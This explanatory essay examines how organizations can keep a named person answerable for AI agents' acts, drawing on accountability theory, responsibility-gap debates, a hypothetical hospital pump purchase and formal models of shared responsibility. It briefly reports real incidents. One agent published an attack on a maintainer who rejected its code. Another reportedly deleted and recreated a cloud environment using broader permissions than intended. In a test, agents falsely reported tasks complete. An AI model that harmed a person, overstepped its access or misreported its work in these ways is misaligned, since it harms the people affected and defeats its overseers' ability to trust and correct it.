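# Keeping a Named Human Answerable for What AI Agents Do

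## What it means for a named person to answer for an agent's act

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It can send messages, buy goods, delete files and move money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. People and firms now give agents work that employees used to do, which raises an old problem of delegation. When an employee does something harmful, a manager can ask the employee to explain it. Asking an agent to explain settles much less, so an organization that uses agents needs a person who will answer for what they do.

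Agents act more than they used to. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly posted agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it, or change something in the outside world. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures are a better measure of what people install than of what their agents then do. Most of these tools do medium-stakes jobs such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

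### From a request to an act

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). But agents all plan and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) emphasizes a loop in which the system acts, takes in the result, and adjusts what it does next. A fixed stock-keeping script, which cannot adjust, might order ten items from the same supplier whenever the shelf runs low, and stop with an error if that supplier has none. An agent with the same job can find another seller, accept a different price or split the purchase. People want agents because they can adapt in this way, but this also means that nobody can tell beforehand from the request what the agent will do.

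Suppose Ms Okafor, a hospital's head of purchasing, tells an agent to keep infusion pumps in stock, with a limit of $50,000 per order. These pumps deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The agent places four orders of ten pumps at $4,500 each, so each order comes to $45,000 and the total is $180,000. It buys through a supplier's sales agent and pays through a bank's payment service. The pumps are under a recall notice, a warning that a product has a fault and needs correction or withdrawal.

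Between Ms Okafor's sentence and the forty pumps lie four stages:

- **Instruction.** Her request joins the standing instructions that the hospital's staff wrote when they set the agent up.
- **Plan.** The language model at the agent's core turns these into steps: count the stock, find a seller, agree a price, order, pay.
- **Tool call.** The model writes out, in a fixed format, the name of a function and the values to put into it, such as the item, the quantity and the payee. An ordinary program reads that text and runs the function, using credentials (keys or passwords) that other systems accept as proof of permission.
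- **Effect.** The supplier books an order and the bank moves money. The result comes back to the model as fresh text, and the loop goes round again.

A bad plan is only text until the tool call runs, so the moment before the call is a natural place for a control. IMDA therefore advises organizations to block a forbidden tool through access controls rather than rely on telling the model not to use it.

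The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer is the organization that configures an agent, gives it tools and credentials, and puts it into use. In the pump case the hospital is both, and Ms Okafor gives her instruction with authority the hospital has delegated to her. Economists also call a human delegate an "agent", but here the word always means software. A consequential act is one that is hard or expensive to undo, or that changes someone's money, rights, health or safety. The pump orders meet nearly all of these criteria.

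### Answering to someone

People use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organizations alone that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a narrow account, developed for public officials, which has the advantage that one can check whether it applies. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship with two sides. One side, the actor, must explain and defend something they did. The other, the forum, can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body. It need not be whoever delegated the task, since a court delegates nothing to the people who appear before it.

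In this relationship, answerability is the actor's duty to explain and justify an act to someone entitled to ask, and to face their judgment. The answerable person is the individual an organization names in advance to bear this duty for a given act or class of acts.

For Bovens, account-giving usually proceeds from informing to questioning to judging. Ms Okafor tells the hospital's finance director what the agent bought. The director asks why she capped the size of each order but not the total. The director then accepts the explanation, reprimands her, or takes away some of her purchasing authority. If nobody could question her, she would be doing little more than releasing information. Scholars disagree about whether the person giving the account must also face possible consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, but he counts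 bad publicity and a blocked decision as well as fines. The stricter view seems better for AI agents, because a deployer could publish every log its agents produce without anybody ever having to defend what is in them.

Good character is also no substitute for having to answer to someone. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by Bovens, later separated accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A conscientious head of purchasing may have the virtue, but the mechanism is missing if nobody at her hospital is in a position to question her.

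An agent can supply much of the information in an account, but a person has to take responsibility for it. Cranefield and Oren, who want software agents to take part in accountability, sketch an earthquake-relief mission in which a delivery robot arrives hours late. When questioned, the robot reports a detour and an unmapped obstacle, and the human operator changes the rule on when robots may request a new map. But when several drones later fail because the operator postponed their maintenance, a supervisor examines the operator's decision and finds it wanting. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent cannot take the person's place. Sanctions don't work on a system that cannot understand or experience consequences.

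### Cause, blame, liability and traceability

Several nearby ideas are easy to confuse with answerability, and each can come apart from it.

A person can be causally responsible for an outcome without being answerable for it. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the accountability scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger helped to bring about the marriage, but nobody is entitled to demand an account of it. People can also be answerable for acts they did not cause, as when a government minister answers to parliament for the acts of officials the minister has never met.

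Blame is different again. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence. Over time the agent's habit of declining low-priority meetings cuts a student off from supervision. The student can demand an answer. The group leader may justify the pattern, by showing that the declined meetings really did matter less than the deadlines they competed with. Or she may excuse it: her instructions should have made an exception for students, but she could not reasonably have known that they needed one. If either reply is good, she has answered and blame does not follow. (Whether she owes an answer even when she did everything right is part of the debate over the responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to answer but no one meets the conditions for answering.)

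Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty, and that person may not be the one who can explain what happened. In interviews analysed by Nguyen and colleagues, one expert compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner, not the dog. To extend the example, if a neighbour was walking the dog, the owner still owes the money where the law makes owners pay regardless of fault, but only the neighbour can explain how the dog got loose. Baum and colleagues likewise treat compensation as a separate question, which is easier to pursue once somebody is answerable but is not settled by answerability.

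Traceability is the ability to follow an act back to its source, but that source may be an account that doesn't identify anyone who can answer for the act. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. Within days, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gave the agent's account name and the number of the rejected submission. But The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account of the incident, described an agent "of unknown ownership", and according to Nguyen and colleagues its operator stayed unidentifiable for more than a week before coming forward. In the meantime the agent was the only visible actor, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took its side.

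### What a system can do and what it may do

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguishes capability (the technical means to perform an act) from authority (the legitimate right to perform it). A clerk who holds the key to a safe has the capability to empty it but knows that the key does not give him the authority. Software does not make this distinction unless someone builds it in. Bucci and Lu argue that an automated system cannot generate its own authority and can only exercise what a person or organization has granted. Where access controls are missing or incomplete, the system acts up to the limit of its capability.

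An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows the two merging. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it set out to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. The Decoder reported that Amazon told Reuters the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and the event affected a single service in one region. The company said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

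If Amazon is right on every point, the agent could delete the environment because an employee could, and nobody had decided that either of them should be able to. Calling this "user error" explains little, because it leaves open who set the permissions.

The pump case is harder because no control failed. Bucci and Lu point out that a credential may state which acts a system can perform without capturing the purposes and conditions behind the grant. Ms Okafor may well have meant that the agent should not spend large sums without her, but the software could check only whether each order stayed under $50,000, and each did. One order for all forty pumps would have failed the same check. The agent had authority to spend $180,000 under the wording of her instruction, though not under any likely reading of her intention. As for the recall, she surely never meant to authorize buying faulty equipment,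 but her instruction did not rule it out.

### Three conditions for answering well

A named person can owe an answer for an agent's act without being able to give a useful one. How useful the answer is depends on whether the person has authority over the act, knows enough about it, and has the power to stop or change it.

The first requirement is authority, because without it naming someone is a formality. Managers often use a chart called a RACI matrix to separate the people who do the work from the one person accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren note that this person is supposed to have "yes or no authority" over the activity. Nguyen and colleagues use "nominal responsibility" for the opposite arrangement, in which someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. Their evidence is thin (six of the 563 passages they coded), so it shows that the problem exists but is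 little help in estimating how common it is.

A named person knows enough to answer for an agent's act if they understand beforehand what the agent can do and where it tends to fail, and can find out afterwards what it did. They need not know every step. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Baum and colleagues discuss at length, similarly requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and monitor their operation. The person cannot always rely on the agent's own report. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise.

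Whether a person can stop or change an agent's act depends partly on time. Article 14 also requires that overseers can interrupt a high-risk system, through a stop button or something like it. But a stop button helps only someone who learns of the act before it is over. Nguyen and colleagues observe that in the matplotlib case, everything from the submission to the published attack happened too fast for a human overseer to intervene. The operator of a fast agent can still change its instructions before the next act.

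Whether anyone owes an answer does not depend on any of this. Baum and colleagues insist that the neglected student is still owed one even if the group leader cannot reconstruct which factors went into the agent's decision. An organization that names a person without authority, knowledge or power also still owes an answer, but its choice of person ensures that the answer will be a bad one.

### Who answers for the pumps?

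Ms Okafor is the obvious candidate, because buying pumps is her job and she gave the instruction. She could tell the finance director that every order respected the limit she set, which is true but does not explain the $180,000. She would do better to admit that she capped the wrong number. She could tell a patient connected to one of the pumps that she did not know of the recall. Whether that excuses her depends on whether she had reason to think that the agent, or anyone else, was checking recall notices. She could have stopped the later orders only if she had heard about the first in time.

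Whoever configured the hospital's agent could also say that nobody asked for a recall check. Someone at the supplier has to explain why its sales agent was offering recalled pumps. The bank could say that it carried out four valid payment instructions. The patient could hear all of these replies, each of which may be accurate, and still not learn who should have prevented the purchase. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and it is the main practical argument for naming the answerable person before anything goes wrong.

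A name does not supply the three conditions, however. Organizations have three main mechanisms for that.

A checkpoint is a point where an agent cannot proceed until an authorized person approves. If there had been one before each payment, Ms Okafor would have seen the first ten pumps and could have asked about them before the hospital paid.

A mandate is a grant of authority with stated limits on purpose, amount, counterparties and duration. An agent acts within those limits without asking. Ms Okafor's instruction was a rudimentary mandate, and a cap on total spending would have stopped the agent well short of $180,000.

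A delegation record is a tamper-evident record of who gave what authority to whom, and what the agent did under that authority. It would let an investigator trace each of the four payments to Ms Okafor's instruction and to whoever at the hospital gave the agent the means to pay.

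## Whether a person can fairly answer for acts they did not foresee

Ms Okafor did not expect her agent to place four orders, and she did not know about the recall. People usually excuse one another for things they could not predict or prevent. If that excuse covers whatever an agent does on its own initiative, checkpoints, mandates and delegation records will only help an organization find someone it would be unfair to question.

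### The argument for a responsibility gap

The worry took its standard form in 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the acts of machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A person can fairly answer for an act only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
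2. Nobody who makes, deploys or uses a learning system has that control or foresight over its particular acts.
3. The system cannot answer for itself.
4. So nobody can fairly answer for those acts.

Matthias first imagines a technician steering a Mars vehicle by radio. The signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself, using what it has learned from the terrain it has already crossed. If this vehicle falls into a hole, it does so without a command from the technician, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the machine gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a learning elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost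 to the company. The elevator had adjusted itself to the traffic in the building, so its maker could not have predicted the delay.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen. Even if they didn't, he thinks blaming the programmers for what an autonomous system does would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft. Sparrow allows that accepting such a risk is enough to make an officer responsible for what existing weapons do, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair he thinks it is to punish the officer. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in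 a way that moved people as human suffering does. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are not mature enough to bear the responsibility themselves.

The two philosophers draw different conclusions. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines and so must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

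### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a risk

Requiring control and foresight is much more plausible for blame than for answering. Matthias starts from two meanings of responsibility: a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, and is a proper target of resentment or praise. He applies the control requirement to both. Yet someone can be a poor target for resentment and still be the right person to ask for an explanation, as a minister often is.

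Even for blame, the requirement is too strict if it ignores earlier decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict how it will behave. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for named accountability, because the named person would have to defend the decision to put the system to work.

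Matthias rests the claim that nobody has control or foresight largely on machines that go on learning while in use. Most language-model agents instead run on a model that stays fixed after training, though the text an agent reads and the notes it keeps still change what it does. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that gaps in responsibility can arise without any learning, for example in large bureaucracies, and agents are hard to predict whether they learn or not. So the claim looks right about particular acts. Ms Okafor, for example, could not have known that her agent would choose that supplier on that day.

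It looks wrong about kinds of act, because she could have known that a limit on each order does not limit the number of orders. Matthias dismisses this sort of general foresight. He writes that knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He seems to dismiss it too quickly. A building's owner cannot use the figure to predict which executive will be stranded, but an owner who is deciding whether to install the elevators needs a failure rate far more than a list of future failures.

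Sparrow's objection is harder to answer. He objects that after the officer gave the order, something else made a choice that led to the deaths. This objection does not depend on unpredictability, which artillery has too. How far it applies to AI agents depends on how much they choose. The hospital's agent chose a supplier and split the purchase, but the hospital chose the goal, the tools and the limit. That seems closer to artillery than to a soldier with purposes of his own. An agent left alone for a year to run the whole purchasing department would be a harder case.

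### Which gaps a name can close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think "the responsibility gap" is at least four problems, and naming a person helps with some of them more than others.

A culpability gap exists when something wrong happens and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Naming someone does not close the gap, because blaming a person who had no fair chance to prevent the harm is scapegoating. Some writers call people blamed this way "moral crumple zones". But naming someone early makes legitimate excuses rarer. A head of purchasing who knows she will answer for the agent's orders has a reason to ask about recalls, and can't say later that she thought it was someone else's job.

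A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their decisions to each other because those decisions relied on an opaque system. The standard example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic program reached its result. Naming an answerable person lets the patient know whom to ask, but it does not make that person better able to explain the result.

The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to a forum in Bovens's sense. When a public body automates its decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book on American welfare systems, in which some contractors could not or would not say why their software had failed. A named official would help a good deal, provided the contract requires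 the supplier to give that official the relevant information.

Finally, there is a gap in active responsibility when the people who build, manage or use a system do not see preventing harm as their duty, or lack the skill or motivation to act on it. Telling them in advance that they will have to answer for harm is almost enough to fix ignorance of the duty, but it does little for skill or motivation. Soldiers may know the law and still use a new weapon illegally because nobody trained them properly or their superiors pressed them to.

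### Four replies to the argument

Some philosophers doubt that the gap matters. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, grants that gaps may occur but thinks we need not worry much about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier compared AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is culpable in such cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They also object to Simpson and Müller's standard, a tolerance for failure "as low as technologically feasible", because it lets technical experts decide when they themselves are to blame.

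The bridge example helps the case for naming someone. When a bridge falls, an inquiry questions the engineers, which is how the public finds out whether anyone was to blame. Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, someone may still need to show that.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody is to blame for a harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. In their view, a machine can instead have a control gap, which means it falls short of the control it would need to keep its risks morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) replaces the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control is useful in practice because they need different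 remedies. A hospital that cannot find out who was responsible needs better records, while one that gave control to the wrong person, or to nobody, needs to change who holds it.

A different response is to accept that the gap exists and ask people to fill it. Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create gaps, and asks whether people can fill them by choice. On one view, a commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener defends a milder view, that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, either before or after it happens. Nyholm and Lang similarly argue that using opaque AI in medicine is permissible if the relevant people voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy for.

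Kiener's version is easier to accept because anyone can promise to find out what went wrong, explain it to the victim and accept criticism of the explanation, even if they did not foresee the harm. Taking the blame is different, since someone who offers to take the blame for a stranger's theft does not become a thief. The promise must also be voluntary, so an employee who has to sign a form or lose her job takes on very little by signing, whatever the form says.

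The reply that best fits delegation places responsibility in the decision to delegate. Baum and colleagues call their version "strict moral answerability". It holds regardless of fault, because the person who set the agent to work had an earlier chance to take precautions. This settles a question left open above. The research-group leader whose agent kept declining a student's meetings owes the student an answer even if she did everything right.

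One objection is that this makes answerability partly a matter of luck. Two managers can give identical agents identical instructions, and only the one whose agent does harm will have to account for herself. This objection would be serious if she faced punishment, but it is less serious when she only has to explain, which is a small burden for a careful person. The reason Baum and colleagues give also limits who has this duty. If a firm requires a junior employee to use an agent whose instructions she cannot change, she has little opportunity to take precautions, and the duty falls on whoever had that opportunity.

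Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions about responsibility unstated. That seems right, since someone who thinks of responsibility as deserving blame will find gaps in more places than someone who thinks of it mainly as a practice of asking for and giving reasons.

### Meaningful human control

If answering depends on what a person could have done beforehand, organizations need to know how to give someone the chance to act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They use a 2018 account by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which covers the whole combination of machines, people and organization and sets two conditions.

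Tracking requires the combination to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that different reasons would lead to different behaviour. Baum and colleagues stress a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to reflect the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The hospital's agent had the same fault. It responded to the stock level and the $50,000 limit but not to the recall, although the hospital wanted the pumps in order to treat patients safely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the people in the system can also do the tracking, so a clerk who checked every order against recall notices would help to meet the condition.

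Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system knows what it can and cannot do, understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does, and is able to fulfil that role. The same person must meet all three requirements. If a car company's managers have the technical ability to avoid accidents but not the motivation, and its drivers have the motivation but not the skill, nobody meets the condition.

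Software engineers have begun to turn this into written requirements. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) insist that accountability stay with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. They give analysts a table for turning a possible gap in responsibility into a written requirement for human oversight. In a user study, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. But most participants were students, and the study did not involve real industrial projects.

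The framework tends to make more people answerable. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this focus is too simple. Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it in order to attract technology companies. They argue that both Uber and the authorities owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

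This is persuasive, but an organization that wants to name one person will still have to choose among several. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital's ward staff may want pumps quickly while its finance office wants them cheaply, and an agent cannot always satisfy both.

### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument that some systems defeat any attempt to hold individuals accountable. They model people and AI agents as participants in a shared system, and give each a share of responsibility for an outcome. A legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

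- Attributability: only participants whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and at least one agent. In such a loop, each member influences the next, and the last influences the first. For example, an agent might propose trades, watch how a trader responds, and adapt its next proposals.

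Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.75 has an autonomy of 0.6. They use the lowest autonomy among the agents in such loops, written Λ, as the figure for the whole system.

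The proof considers an outcome that only members of the smallest loop can affect. Every member's prediction of it has to pass through an agent whose choices are partly hidden, so Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody can predict it with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, no share can be larger than that either. If the loop has |C_min| members, their shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is out of reach whenever

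Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

For a loop of one person and one agent, the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If autonomy is 0.6, each can carry at most 0.4 of the responsibility. Together they can carry 0.8, which leaves 0.2 that belongs to nobody. For a loop of four, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If autonomy is 0.6, the four members can carry up to 1.6 between them, more than the full responsibility of 1. If autonomy is 0.8, each can carry only 0.2, and 0.2 is again left over.

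Small loops therefore reach the limit sooner. Tibebu and Shemtaga state the reverse in one passage, but their formula is clear. The result is strange because it reverses the problem of many hands. In this model, adding participants makes a full division easier, because each brings another allowance of foresight.

The theorem does not apply to systems with no mixed loop, however autonomous their agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review AI-drafted policies when the AI does not receive their reactions within the same decision cycle. The pump purchase would be exempt too, even though it is very hard to work out who should answer for it. Ms Okafor gave one instruction and did not respond between orders, and the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent reacted only to each other, with no person in the loop.

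Tibebu and Shemtaga also work through two examples, using illustrative figures rather than measurements. A hospital with five physicians and three AI systems is far below its threshold (0.175 against 0.667), and a trading firm is just below its threshold (0.621 against 0.667). If the trading agents' autonomy rose to 0.70, a tenth of the responsibility would have no owner. Tibebu and Shemtaga's tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems show that the model is internally consistent, but they acknowledge that this does not show it fits real deployments.

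### What a defender of named accountability can reject

Tibebu and Shemtaga present their result as a choice for organizations, which can reduce autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or stop requiring that each person's share reflect what they caused and could foresee.

A defender of named accountability should reject the foreseeability bound, because the person who answers for delegating a task does not claim to have predicted the act. The bound is also much stricter than the ordinary idea of foreseeability. Suppose a truck driver, with no AI involved, skips a brake check, which leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, and the truck does crash. The bound would let the driver carry at most a thousandth of the responsibility. Courts and ordinary people ask instead whether the risk was predictable enough to guard against. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that legitimate divisions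 of responsibility exist below the threshold avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the participants' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1.

Without the bound, the other three axioms are easy to satisfy, because the whole share can go to one person in the loop whose actions affected the outcome. But an organization may want to name someone outside the loop, such as the manager who chose the agent's instructions and tools. The attributability axiom prevents this, because the model used in the proof defines the outcome as one that nobody outside the loop can affect. That definition doesn't fit most delegation, since whoever configures an agent influences everything it does afterwards.

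Completeness is also doubtful, since it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided. If two people each owe a patient a full explanation, neither has only half a duty. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of the axiom, but that doctrine lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants, which does not look like shares adding up to 1. Relaxing the axiom so that only 80% of responsibility needs an owner raises the threshold for a loop of two from 0.5 to 0.6, but a limit remains. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

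The model also assigns shares to AI agents, which cannot answer for anything. In a loop of one person and one agent with autonomy of 0.4, below the threshold, the person can carry at most 0.6 and the agent must carry the rest. If only people could hold shares, a loop with one person would have no legitimate division at any autonomy above zero. So even a division that is legitimate under the theorem may not satisfy a defender of named accountability.

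Some of the technical assumptions matter less. Tibebu and Shemtaga model an agent's behaviour as a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what it decides independently, and they show that small departures from this assumption change the result only slightly. They also assume that each loop settles into a single stable pattern and that the network of influences stays fixed during the analysis.

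The cap on prediction is a more serious problem. Even if an agent's reasoning were completely hidden, anyone who knew that it failed nine times out of ten could predict the next failure with a probability of 0.9. A derivation in the appendix accounts for how common an outcome is, but the theorem does not. The theorem is therefore least reliable for frequent failures, which a deployer has the least excuse for ignoring.

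Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no amount of transparency or auditing can restore accountability while autonomy stays above the threshold. For transparency, this is true largely by definition, because their measure of autonomy includes how few of the agent's beliefs the supervisor shares. If Ms Okafor could better see what her agent was about to do and why, the agent would count as less autonomous, even if it kept choosing suppliers exactly as before.

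## Who should answer: user, supervisor, executive or firm

If someone has to answer for the decision to delegate, an organization needs to work out whose decision it was. Suppose that at Ms Okafor's hospital, a digital systems manager chose the agent's tools and permissions, and a chief operating officer runs both the manager's department and Ms Okafor's. Suppose the hospital had also employed a payments clerk to approve each order. The hospital itself and the company that developed the language model are also candidates. The table shows each candidate's authority, knowledge and power to intervene.

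| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Okafor, the user | Over what the hospital buys | What the pumps are for, but perhaps not how the agent works | Can change the instruction, and can cancel an order if she hears of it in time |
| Payments clerk | Over one payment at a time | Only what the approval request shows | Can refuse the order on the screen, but cannot change the limit |
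| Digital systems manager | Over the agent's tools and permissions | How the agent works, but little about pumps | Can cut off the agent's access at once |
| Chief operating officer | Over both departments | Little about any particular order | Can end the project or make the departments cooperate |
| The hospital | Over everything its staff control | Scattered among its staff | Acts only through its staff |
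| Model developer | Over the model, but not over purchases | How the model tends to fail, but nothing about this hospital | Can change or withdraw the model for all its customers |

The clerk should answer for approving anything he could see was wrong, and for little else. His name would be on every approval, but each order came to $45,000, which was within the limit, and he could have caught the recall only if someone had shown him the recall notices.

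The model developer is the weakest candidate. It owes the hospital an honest account of the model's known faults, but it had no say in what the agent bought. The chief operating officer has plenty of authority but knows very little about the purchases. She could explain why the hospital let an agent buy medical equipment, but probably not why the agent placed four orders.

That leaves Ms Okafor and the digital systems manager, who each have about half of what they need to answer for the agent. She knows that recalled pumps are dangerous, and he knows how to connect the agent to a list of recalls. The hospital should probably name Ms Okafor, because the agent does her department's work and she decides what counts as a good purchase. But the hospital would then have to let her change the agent's limits and suspend it herself, and require the manager to tell her what the agent cannot do.

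IMDA's framework describes a similar arrangement at PwC Singapore for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the system's responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, engineers build and monitor the system, and specialists check each draft. The stakes are lower than in buying infusion pumps, but the owner has a defined job and others have a duty to help with it.

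### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding the organization responsible as a whole. He thought both approaches overlook what individual officials did and whether they had a good excuse.

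Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts one of her examples, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many people contributed to the accidents, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to see the responsibility of the key individuals.

The way an organization makes decisions can make this better or worse. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study procedures in which n participants act once each, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones chose. A formula γ is true if the outcome is acceptable and false if it isn't. When the participants choose s₁, …, sₙ, participant i is responsible if:

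1. γ(s₁, …, sₙ) is false, and
2. i had some option t for which γ(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, t, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) is true whatever later choices xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ the others make.

A participant is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have guaranteed a good one. A procedure is gap-free if every bad outcome has at least one responsible participant, and diffusion-free if no bad outcome has more than one.

Suppose three managers vote in turn on whether to buy the recalled pumps, and the purchase goes ahead if at least two approve. There are four ways to end up with the pumps:

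| Votes, in order | Who could have guaranteed that the purchase failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve, approve | Nobody | Gap |
| Approve, approve, reject | Nobody | Gap |
| Approve, reject, approve | The third manager | One person responsible |
| Reject, approve, approve | The second and third managers | Diffusion |

When all three approve, the first manager can say that the other two might have outvoted her. The second can say that rejecting would only have left the choice to the third. By the time the third votes, the purchase already has its two approvals. So in this model, nobody is responsible for a unanimous mistake.

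If any of the three managers can block the purchase alone, the gap disappears, but all three are then responsible for every bad purchase. Jiang and Naumov worry that sharing responsibility like this leads people to blame each other or wait for someone else to step in. It still seems better than a gap, because a hospital can fairly pick one of several people who could have stopped a purchase to answer for it, but not someone who couldn't have.

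Giving one person the whole decision avoids both problems, and sometimes changing the order in which people choose does too. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a man and a woman in the same colour. If the woman chooses her costume first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible.

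A hospital with three voters can check its procedure by listing all eight combinations of votes. Every extra voter doubles the list, and Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient method works for every procedure. Ruling out gaps requires showing that for every bad outcome, some participant had an option that would have prevented it under all later choices. This pattern of "every", "some" and "all" makes the problem Π₃-complete. Ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete, which is one level easier, and surprisingly, ruling out both gaps and diffusion at once is also Π₂-complete.

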